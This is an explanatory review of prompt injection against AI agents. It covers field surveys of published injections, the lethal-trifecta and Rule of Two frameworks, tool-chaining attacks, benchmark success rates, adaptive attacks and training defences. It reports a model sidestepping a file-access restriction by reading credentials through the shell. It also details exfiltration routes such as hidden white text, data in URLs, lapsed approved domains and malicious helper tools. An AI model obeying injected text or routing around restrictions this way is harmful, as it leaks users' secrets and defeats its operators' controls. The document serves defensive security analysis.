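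### Attempts found on the live web and on GitHub

Two studies from 2026 searched for injections that people had published. The first, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026), searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. After a partly manual review to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject, 12,075 injections remained on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of two other databases, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

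Few of these tried to steal anything:

- **Disruption.** Some 8,900 tried to disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce nonsense.
- **Protecting content.** About 4,100 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- **Catching bots.** About 3,100 tried to expose automated visitors, for instance by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word.
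- **Promotion.** About 1,500 asked for favourable treatment of a product, a source or a job applicant.
- **Theft and sabotage.** Only 13 sought private data, nine of them the agent's system prompt and four its secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table.

A further 2,600 told the agent to drop its task, for no purpose that the researchers could identify.

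In the Common Crawl data, website operators themselves placed 81 percent of the injections, often in technical headers that browsers don't display. Another 18 percent came from people posting content such as job advertisements, and under 2 percent from users' comments. Many of these injections are part of a dispute between site owners and the companies that collect their pages. An instruction not to train on a page is technically an injection, because an outsider is trying to direct the model, but it does not make an agent act against its user.

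The researchers also tested whether models obeyed the injected instructions, running 5,200 trials in which 13 models were asked to summarize pages. Smaller models complied up to 8 percent of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page kept its HTML structure. Summarizing gives a model little opportunity to do harm, so these figures don't measure how often an agent with a shell or an email account would have acted on the instructions.

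The count probably misses the most dangerous injections. A search for stock phrases cannot find a polite request that imitates the user, which is the kind of text that gave Ye and colleagues their best results. The crawl also leaves out emails, private messages and pages behind a login, which Trail of Bits and Salt Labs used in their demonstrations.

The second study looked at GitHub, where agents more often hold credentials. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly (2026) searched issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems and confirmed 2,281 cases, about 16 per million items. Only about one item in 3.3 million was an attack on someone else's agent. These attacks targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues, review code and run automated tests.

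A Japanese news summary, Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, reports that 67 percent of the 2,281 cases came from development teams that used hidden comments to instruct their own agents or coordinate several of them. Defending agents by stripping all hidden text before they read it would also remove these teams' instructions. Only 43 cases were attacks. Of those, 44 percent sought credentials, and 44 percent targeted the repositories of large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. One was an issue submitted to Google's Gemini CLI project that looked like a normal bug report apart from its hidden text.

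The researchers replayed the 43 attacks against five models. Four never complied. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind a project might choose for sorting large numbers of issues, tried to carry out eight. Real attackers have therefore published text that can hijack a current model, and an agent that used this model and held a secret could have leaked it. Nakibly's figures do not show that any agent leaked a secret this way. They also omit attacks in plain sight, so they would not include Guan's pull request title.

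Neither study could observe what happened after an agent read the text. Evidence of a successful theft would be in the victim's logs and account records, which the victim may have no reason to check. So the studies are better evidence that people attempt these attacks than that the attacks fail.

Less is publicly known about who the serious attackers are. According to Spargo's *The hidden security risks of using AI agents for everyday tasks*, Google's security researchers described in April 2026 how malicious websites could manipulate agents that browse the web and try to steal data or cause destruction. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. Ready-made tools would let people without Guan's or Levi's skills attempt such attacks, but a report that criminals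 are building them does not confirm that anyone has lost data to them.

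## Which combinations of tools make a hijack dangerous

The thefts that researchers demonstrated on GitHub, in email and in browsers all followed one route. A stranger's text reached the model, the agent could read something private, and some request carried the private data to a place where the stranger could see it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave the combination its name and warned that an attacker can easily steal data from any agent that has all three parts:

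- **Access to private data.** The agent can read something the attacker can't, such as mail, internal documents or a private repository. People often connect tools to a model for exactly this purpose.
- **Exposure to untrusted content.** Text or images that an attacker controls can get into the model's context. An email tool is enough, because anyone can write to the address.
- **A way to communicate externally.** The agent can cause data to leave. A request to an outside service will do, and so will loading an image or offering the user a link to click.

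An attacker can steal data through prompt injection only if the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send data out. Without private data, the agent may follow the injected instructions but has nothing to leak. If it reads only what its user and developer wrote, it never receives the attacker's instructions. If it can't send data out, it may fetch the secret, but the attacker won't receive it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft even when the model doesn't notice the attack, which is why Willison prefers this approach to products that promise to detect injections. He considers a filter that catches 95 percent of attacks a failure because an attacker can keep rewording the text until it gets through.

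MCP users can assemble the trifecta without noticing when they connect servers from different authors. Even a single server may supply all three parts. For example, GitHub's official MCP server could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests that revealed what it had read.

Developers usually cut the channel for sending data out, because this restricts the user least. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT, which restricts the network requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison approves of it because fixed rules enforce the restriction, rather than a model that an attacker could also mislead. OpenAI acknowledges that injected text can still reach the model and distort its answers. The mode also removes some functions, so OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at unusual risk. Willison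 infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

To stop a hijacked agent from sending data out, a vendor has to close every route, and Willison describes three cases where vendors missed one. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own file service, and a security firm got the agent to upload files there into an attacker's account. Salesforce had approved a domain whose registration later lapsed, and researchers registered it and used it to collect sales leads. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking, and those emails could contain images that loaded from outside sites when the user opened them.

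Closing every channel for sending data out does not stop an attacker who wants to destroy something. The attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that changes something important. A bug report could lead an agent to wipe a database, or a web page could persuade it to release a sabotaged version of a program. In either case the agent sends nothing to anyone and may have read nothing private. A sabotaged release can also reopen a closed channel, because the released software runs elsewhere with its own network access.

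### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (October 2025) covers destructive acts as well as theft. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to communicate externally or change anything that lasts, such as a file, a database or an account setting. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of these properties in one session. If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does.

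Meta's rule takes its form from one that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, has had since 2019 (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). *The Rule Of 2* lets code combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Chromium's programmers assume that such code will have bugs, so they limit what a bug can do. Meta likewise assumes that models will be vulnerable to injections.

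Its main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that reads a user's mail and answers it. A spam message tells the bot to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them. The developer could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment with no real mailbox, or let it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Any one of these stops the theft. Meta applies the rule to three more imaginary agents:

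- **A travel assistant** searches the web and knows the user's private details. It may not book or pay without confirmation, and may not open web addresses that it has made up itself.
- **A research assistant** browses freely and fills in forms. It works in an isolated browser without the user's logins, and has little private information beyond the request itself.
- **An internal coding agent** changes production systems without asking. It reads only material whose authorship the company can trace to people it trusts.

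Meta's diagram of the rule first marked every combination of two properties as "safe". Within days, Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised the rule but objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's middle property includes any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without that property can write and communicate freely, but only where nothing important is at stake, for example in a tight sandbox (an isolated environment). Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

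With Ayzenberg's reply, the rule holds, but it gives developers less freedom over destructive acts than "pick two" suggests. An agent that can delete or deploy something important already has two of the properties, because it has access to a sensitive system and can change state. The developer then has to keep untrusted content out, require approval, or take the dangerous tool away.

Meta also allows an agent to change its properties partway through a session. It could start by browsing the internet with no access to anything sensitive, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The switch has to be one-way, because an injection picked up while browsing stays in the context. That injection could still do damage inside those systems, so the agent should also lose the ability to write to them.

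Counting by session has another gap because some agents keep memory between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a crafted document, found in an ordinary web search, can corrupt an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. An agent could browse on Monday and handle private files on Friday, and have only two of the properties on each day. Its developer should count any memory that untrusted content may have shaped as untrusted content.

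### Sources, sinks and three disputed agents

OpenAI looks for the paths an attack could take from a source to a sink. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects a few customers to succeed by lying or making threats, so its computers cap the refund, whatever the worker believes.

OpenAI applied this to ChatGPT with a check called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. If it finds one, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent look for another way to proceed. OpenAI relies on this check partly because the most effective injections now resemble scams aimed at people, and a filter on incoming text would have to recognize a lie, often without the necessary context.

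The three approaches lead to different decisions about some agents. For example, an agent might sort documents sent in by strangers and delete duplicates from a company's disk, with no network connection. It passes Willison's test, because it can't send data out. It fails Meta's, because it reads untrusted content, has access to a system the company depends on and can change that system. A developer using OpenAI's approach would restrict the deletion call, perhaps by having it move files to a folder from which a person can restore them.

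Meta's research assistant passes both Willison's test and Meta's rule because it has no private data to lose. But a malicious page could lead it to submit spam through forms on other people's websites, which Meta's rule doesn't cover. A developer looking for sinks would find the form submission and have to decide whether harm to strangers counts.

An email assistant that asks its user to approve each message is harder to judge. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. Meta and OpenAI both accept a person's approval as a safeguard, so whether they would consider the assistant safe depends on how carefully people read what they approve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which 1,053 paid participants used Claude Code and received one permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through. Only 13.6 percent refused it, Willison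 reports. Anthropic was arguing for replacing those requests with its own automatic classifier, which it says would have blocked 89 percent of the commands. Even so, the result weakens the case for any design that depends on a tired user refusing a dangerous request. Approval may work better for a rare and important step, such as a payment, than for requests every few minutes, but the test did not measure that.

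### What each kind of tool contributes

All three approaches require a developer to know what each tool can do, and the answer depends on the machine and accounts behind the tool as much as on its purpose:

| Tool | Reads outsiders' text? | Reaches private data? | Sends data out? | Changes state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, logged out | Yes, on any page | Little beyond the conversation | Yes, in web addresses and forms | A little, through public forms |
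| Browser, logged in | Yes, including private messages | Yes, in every account with an open login | Yes | Yes, with the user's rights |
| Shell, no network | Yes, if outsiders wrote files on the machine | Yes, whatever the shell's account can read | Not directly | Yes |
| Shell with network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| File tool | Yes, if outsiders wrote any of the files | Yes, in the folders it can open | Not directly, though other software may send what it writes | Yes |
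| Deployment tool | Rarely, for example in build logs | Sometimes, such as secrets used in a release | Yes, if outsiders can see the release | Yes, for everyone who uses the software |

The file tool can expose the agent to untrusted content. UT Austin's list of untrusted sources includes emails and web pages, as well as dependencies (packages of other people's code that a project relies on) and stale files, both of which can already be on the user's disk when the agent starts work.

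A shell with network access provides every capability in the row because it can run any program on the machine. It can download a page, search the disk for passwords, upload what it finds and delete the rest. It may lack the user's web logins, but it can often read access keys that are just as useful, since developers keep them in files and environment variables.

The shell also weakens restrictions on the other tools. In November 2025 PromptArmor, a security company, attacked Antigravity, Google's coding editor, through a web page that posed as an integration guide. Antigravity's file tools refused to open a credentials file because the project had listed it as off limits. The model reasoned that the shell might not have the same restriction and used it to read the file. Antigravity's browser could then send the credentials to the attacker, because its default list of approved sites included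 one where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests.

A shell tool's schema may define a single argument, the command text, and it is the same whether or not the machine holds the keys to a company's servers.

A logged-in browser gives an agent access to the user's accounts. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request. An agent working in that browser sends the same cookie, so the bank or mail service treats its requests as the user's. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions someone has authorized. A user who asks for a summary of a news article hasn't authorized the agent to use their bank account, but the browser doesn't enforce that limit. Opening the article and confirming a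 transfer can both be click commands sent through the same tool.

OpenAI recognized this when it launched its Atlas browser in October 2025. Atlas includes a logged-out mode, in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials. Stuckey recommended this mode for any task that does not need the user's accounts, and thought logged-in mode was best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites. For sensitive sites, OpenAI added a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent whenever the user looked away. Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site shortly after the launch, and the agent kept working while he used another application. He thinks it is unfair to leave such security decisions to users.

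### Tools that are safe alone and dangerous together

For these tests, an agent has every property that any of its tools has. If one tool reads strangers' messages, another reads private files and a third opens web addresses, the agent has the full trifecta although no single tool does. Adding a tool can add properties but never removes any, so a reviewer who approves tools one at a time can approve every tool in a dangerous agent. Chu likewise points out that a sequence of permitted actions can cause harm even when no single action is harmful by itself.

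In September 2025, the researcher Abi Raghuram showed how two ordinary abilities of an AI assistant could be combined to leak data from Notion, a program for shared notes and documents. Notion's new agent could read a team's documents and search the web, and its search tool also accepted web addresses. Raghuram hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background. When asked to summarize the PDF, the agent put the names of a company's clients and the revenue from each into a web address and used the search tool to look it up, which sent the data out of Notion.

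Raghuram's tools were not malicious. *Les Dissonances*, a paper by Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, examines what happens when one tool in the set is malicious. The other tools may have no flaw in their code, and the malicious one has no direct access to their data. It gets that data from the model, which passes results between tools as it works.

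Their examples begin with a helper that looks useful. A finance tool finds news about a company but requires the company's stock ticker, so the attacker offers a tool that converts names to tickers. The model calls the helper just before the finance tool, even though the model already knew the ticker. Li and colleagues call this hijacking the agent's control flow, meaning the order in which it runs its tools. The helper can then do two kinds of harm:

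- **Harvesting.** The helper asks for more data than its job requires. One helper claimed to check a location for an airport search, and asked for the user's own address as well. If the address was anywhere in the context, the model supplied it.
- **Polluting.** The helper corrupts what the other tools receive or return. One, posing as a checker of financial data, raised every stock price by 10 percent. In another test, an agent looking for Netflix's share price got the ticker for Nike.

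To measure how common the problem was, the researchers built Chord, a program that writes a malicious helper for a given tool and tests it on an agent. They collected 281 tools from LangChain and LlamaIndex, two popular kits for building agents, and could run 66 of them. For each of the 66, Chord tried helpers that ran before the target and helpers that ran after it, with five tasks each. The researchers counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack worked at least once.

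| Attack | Vulnerable tools, of 66 |
|---|---|
| Hijacking (the helper runs just before or after the target) | 50 (76%) |
| Harvesting | 48 (73%) |
| Polluting | 45 (68%) |

Chord counted a LangChain tool as hijacked if an attack succeeded in at least one of five tasks, which is a low threshold. Of the tools that met it, more than half were hijacked in all five tasks by a helper placed before them.

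These figures apply to agents that already have the malicious tool installed, so they don't show that three quarters of agents are open to attack. The researchers consider such an installation realistic because developers often import whole bundles of tools, many of them written by volunteers. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but a better model might not help. The helpers that ran before the target hijacked GPT-4o in 75 percent of attempts, against 58 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 26 percent for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. The small model often failed to understand that one tool depended on another, so the attack often failed too.

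Four earlier defences made no clear difference in a test on ten of the tools. With helpers placed before their targets, harvesting succeeded in 49 percent of attempts without a defence and in 50 to 59 percent with one. Ten tools are too few to rank the defences, but they plausibly all failed because the helper looks like part of the task. Delimiters around a tool's output and a detector for injected prompts both guard against stray instructions in that output, but a ticker helper returns only a ticker, which contains no instructions. A filter that removes tools the user's request doesn't need will keep a helper that appears to be needed. Trimming the data passed to tools does little when the helper asks for data that seems to fit its job.

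Every argument the model writes for a tool that an outsider operates is sent to that outsider. A developer is therefore wrong to record a currency converter or a spelling checker as unable to send data out if it runs on someone else's server.

### Whether any useful agent passes

People want agents that read and answer their mail, or fix reported bugs and publish the fixes. These agents must handle untrusted content, have private access and be able to act. If nearly every useful agent fails these tests, a developer might reasonably question the purpose of the tests. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within these limits, such as background processes that run with nobody present to approve actions.

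The tests apply to a single session, and one product can use several. An agent could sort public bug reports in a session without credentials, and release software in another that never receives the reports. The separation fails if the first session passes a free-form summary to the second, because an attacker's instructions can survive in the summary. Passing only an issue number and a category from a fixed list leaves almost no room for instructions.

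An agent can also have one of these properties to a limited degree. Email-Bot is still useful if it can write freely to the user's existing contacts and needs approval only to write to strangers. Meta's travel assistant can still find hotels even though it can't pay for one without the user's approval. Each restriction has exceptions that the developer has to check, as the approved domains at Anthropic and Salesforce showed, but it removes a good deal of danger and makes the agent only slightly less convenient.

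Some agents will still fail the tests, and their developers may decide to deploy them anyway. That can be a sound decision for a hobby project with nothing to steal and a backup of every file, but it is a poor one for an agent that has a company's deployment credentials and reads bug reports from anybody. The tests are most useful for telling these two cases apart before an attacker does, even though both agents fail.

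Anthropic says its models and classifier now resist injections well enough for people to use such agents safely. In an evaluation it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in Claude Code's auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a package that includes instructions for the agent to fetch some model files with a second package before running the tests. The second package then steals all the data it can reach. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode would catch that, and would rather run agents where the data and tools within reach can't do much harm.

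## How often injections succeed, and how far training and filters help

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. In the Trajectory Labs test, the rate was 0 percent, with no successful injection in 720 attempts. Developers publish these rates as evidence that their agents are safe to use. But the rate depends on what the agent can do, what the attacker wants, how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker learns from the failures. Anthropic measured 0 percent for one Claude model in one environment and 79 percent for the same model in another.

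### What counts as a success

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, count an attack as successful only if the injected text changed the agent's behaviour and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. This leaves out mistakes the agent would have made anyway. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, run each task first with a clean web page and then with a poisoned one, and count an attack as successful only if the agent keeps a secret with the clean page and leaks it with the poisoned one.

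Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because the agent may never have read the injection. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, placed an injection in the result of an agent's first tool call, its second, or a later one, and tested each position on 20 tasks. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, obeyed 60 percent of the time at the first position, 20 percent at the second, 10 percent at the third and never after that. Most of this drop came from agents that never read the injection. At the second position, for example, the agent finished its task before reaching the injection in 13 of the 20 trials. When the agent did read it, it obeyed in 12 of 18 trials at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third, which is too few trials to establish a trend.

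An agent can also escape an injection by abandoning the user's task, so researchers report how many ordinary tasks it completes with and without an attack. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, rejects any defence that reaches an attack success rate of zero because the agent has stopped acting.

### One attempt and a hundred

If each injection attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 1 percent success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

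This result depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If two of 100 agents obey a certain injection half the time and the other 98 always ignore it, one attempt against an agent picked at random still succeeds 1 percent of the time. But 100 attempts against that agent will almost certainly succeed at least once if it is one of the two, and never otherwise, so the attacker's chance is only about 2 percent.

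The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in tests by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 percent within ten and 63 percent within 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, the rates would be 38 percent within ten attempts and 99 percent within 100. The measured rates are close to this at ten attempts but far lower at 100, so some situations evidently resist an attacker much longer than others.

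Success rates can also be measured per attempt, as the share of all tries that worked, or per scenario, as the share of scenarios in which at least one try worked. The per-scenario rate is always at least as high when each scenario gets the same number of tries, and it better describes the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

### AgentDojo and LivePI

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a benchmark that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent simulated tools in four settings: an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. Each attack case pairs an ordinary request with an attacker's goal, which is planted in content the agent reads while working on the request. Researchers check separately whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks,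 so researchers can easily compare defences against the same text, but a developer could also build a defence that stops those attacks and little else.

Zhao and colleagues built LivePI, which they released in May 2026, to get closer to real use. They installed OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines, on a rented virtual machine. They connected it to working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, a live browser, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The attacker had five goals:

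- send out wallet information from the agent's files
- switch off the firewall
- download and run a script
- forward a summary of the inbox
- transfer cryptocurrency

The researchers combined these goals with different places to put the injection and different ways to word it, which gave 169 cases. They ran each case with five models:

| Where the injection arrives | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
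|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| File on the machine | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public tutorial on GitHub | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

Injections sent through group chat succeeded against every model because OpenClaw put group members' messages into the context with the user role, whereas tool results had their own role. An outsider who had never been allowed to message the agent directly could therefore address it in a group with the user's authority. Training a model to prioritize some roles over others can't help if the program labels an attacker's messages as the user's.

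The totals depend heavily on the mix of cases. Of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures, 15 came from group chat. In the other 154 cases, the attacker succeeded only three times (about 2 percent). Weighting all five rows equally would raise the model's total from 10.7 percent to about 30 percent. Neither total predicts how often a given person's agent would fail, because that depends on which channels the person connects.

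Zhao and colleagues ran each case once per model, so chance may account for some of the smaller differences. A model from the GPT-5.3 family judged the results, although the researchers also checked concrete effects such as sent emails and transactions. The four repository cases show that the attack can work, but they are too few to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Rates that developers report

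Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports they issue with new models. Anthropic's cards give the most detail in the figures below, which run to July 2026:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 0% after 200 attempts |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
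| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, no safeguards | 31.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, with safeguards | 0.5% per attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent | 0% across 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's general test | 3.1% on one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |

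The two environments for Opus 4.6 come from WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026), which concludes that injection depends on the surface, not the model. The comparison does show that the surface matters a lot.

Injection success rates also depend on the model. On Gray Swan's general test, they ranged from 2.0 percent for Opus 5 to 43.9 percent for Luna, one of the smaller GPT-5.6 models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these figures from Anthropic's card. Anthropic published the comparison, and its own model had the lowest rate.

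VentureBeat reported that, in the same browser tests, injections against Opus 4.8 had a success rate of 31.5 percent with Anthropic's safeguards off and 0.5 percent with them on. Most of the protection in that product therefore came from safeguards outside the model. In the graphical interface, which ran Opus 4.6, an attacker who kept trying still had a better than even chance of success with safeguards on.

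The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no injections succeeded across 129 scenarios. Anthropic had earlier measured a 1 percent success rate for an attacker that combined many known techniques, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk rather than a solved problem.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, covers less. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a robustness score in which higher is better. That score can't be compared with Anthropic's rates, because developers have already had the chance to train against known attacks. The available comparisons for Google come from third-party tests. Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5 also covered Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, with attack success rates as high as 92 percent,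 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest total in LivePI.

### Attackers who revise their text

A static test uses attack text written in advance. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the text against the specific model or defence until it works or the budget runs out. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

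The researchers' attacks all repeat one cycle of trying text, scoring the result and using the score to write better text. In one version, a language model proposes changes and a genetic algorithm keeps the most promising candidates. In another, reinforcement learning trains a model to write attacks. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

Two of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. One injection that beat sandwiching presented the attacker's action as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task. Repeating the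 user's task doesn't help against that, because the agent already treats the attacker's action as part of the task.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some defences, feedback such as a detector's confidence score. Real attackers may have neither. The results therefore show that a defence can fail, but are weaker evidence of how hard it would be for an ordinary criminal to break it. But the success of the human competitors makes the results harder to dismiss. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

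Rahman and Kim's study from August 2026 suggests that an attack that takes much less effort can work. They gave a simple agent a fake secret, told it not to disclose the secret, and asked it to summarize a web page. Ten kinds of injection that openly asked for the secret all failed against GPT-4o. When the injections instead made the secret look like a routine part of the request, such as a required technical field, GPT-4o leaked it in 40 percent of trials overall, and in every trial with the two strongest versions.

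When the researchers paraphrased one strong injection five ways, the success rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent depending on the wording. An attacker who picked a paraphrase at random would succeed 52 percent of the time, and an attacker who tried three would succeed at least once about 96 percent of the time.

The 96 percent applies to rewordings of an idea the researchers already knew worked. When they wrote 13 pages around new ideas, none succeeded in 130 trials. An attacker would therefore want to copy a working template, and a low success rate for one version of it means little. The experiment was also small and artificial, since the agent took a single step, and the models are now old.

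Rahman and Kim also tried four payloads on ChatGPT, using their own account and a fake secret, and none of the 48 valid trials leaked it. The same payloads had worked on GPT-4o through OpenAI's API. They could not tell whether a filter, a stricter system prompt or a different model made the difference. Zero leaks in 48 trials is still statistically compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4 percent.

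### Training a model to resist

Ye and colleagues found that models trained to rank the developer's and user's instructions above text from tools can still misidentify who wrote a piece of text. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, has this training. An adaptive search attack succeeded against it in 37 of 40 AgentDojo cases (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *PIPETTE*).

In adversarial training, the developer collects injections that fool the model, then trains it to finish the user's task in spite of them. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2 percent of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained in this general way. Nasr and colleagues raised that to 96 percent with an adaptive search. The PIPETTE researchers' search succeeded only 12.5 percent of the time against an 8-billion-parameter model with a version of the same defence, compared with 17.5 percent without it. But they used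 a small attacking model with about 250 tries per case, and the target finished only 40 percent of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to carry out some of the attacker's tasks as well.

Models trained on known attacks may learn those attacks too narrowly. The PIPETTE researchers tested this with RL-Hammer and PISmith, two automated tools that use reinforcement learning to write injections. Both tools attacked the same two small models on 560 practice cases. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith found 7,132 working injections and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Against Llama-8B, PISmith found 1,783 and RL-Hammer found 1,671.

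The researchers then trained each model on each tool's collection by two methods. Supervised training has the model imitate recorded correct behaviour, while reinforcement learning rewards it for finishing the user's task without doing the attacker's. Finally, they attacked the trained models with three methods that neither tool had used. The table gives the number of successful attacks, out of 40 cases, for whichever of the three methods did best:

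| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's larger collection | PIPETTE's collection, the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four set-ups. Two of those gaps are only one and two cases, which chance could easily produce, so most of the evidence for the finding is in the first row. Large collections are not bad in themselves, because PIPETTE's, in the last column, was the largest and gave the best defence every time.

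The researchers attribute this to repetition. An attack-writing tool is rewarded for every success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse the trick with new wording. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these compared only the words. PIPETTE has a language model describe how each successful injection works, groups the descriptions into a list of basic tricks, and gives an extra reward for a success that the list doesn't explain. The researchers' explanation fits the results, though Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* notes that nobody has checked the automatic grading of tricks against human judgement.

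Training can also make an agent less useful. Llama-8B finished 39 of 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks before training and only 15 after supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection. So part of its apparent resistance may come from doing less. PIPETTE's training stage tries to avoid this by scoring each token the model writes:

score = log [ P(token, if told to ignore the injection) / P(token, if told to obey it) ]

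A token gets a positive score if the model would be more likely to write it while ignoring the attacker, and training encourages those tokens. The model therefore gets credit for the parts of its work that serve the user, even when the whole attempt fails. With the full PIPETTE method, Llama-8B finished 40 of the 97 tasks. Adaptive search still succeeded in 10 percent of the cases on GPT-OSS-20B, 5 percent on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2.5 percent on Llama-8B. Those searches did not use any knowledge of how PIPETTE works, so an attacker who designed text against it might do better.

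CounterSteer, a defence by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft, changes a model's internal activations and not its weights. He compared the activations when the model followed an injection with those when it ignored one, and found a direction that pushed the model towards obeying. The defence subtracts that direction from the activations at every token of every tool result, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. Against an adaptive attacker, it cut the attack success rate from 67 to 17.5 percent on one model and from 73 to 18.8 percent on another. It worked less well when the attacker changed only an argument of a tool call the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message. Only someone who runs the model directly can apply it.

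### Filters that look for injections

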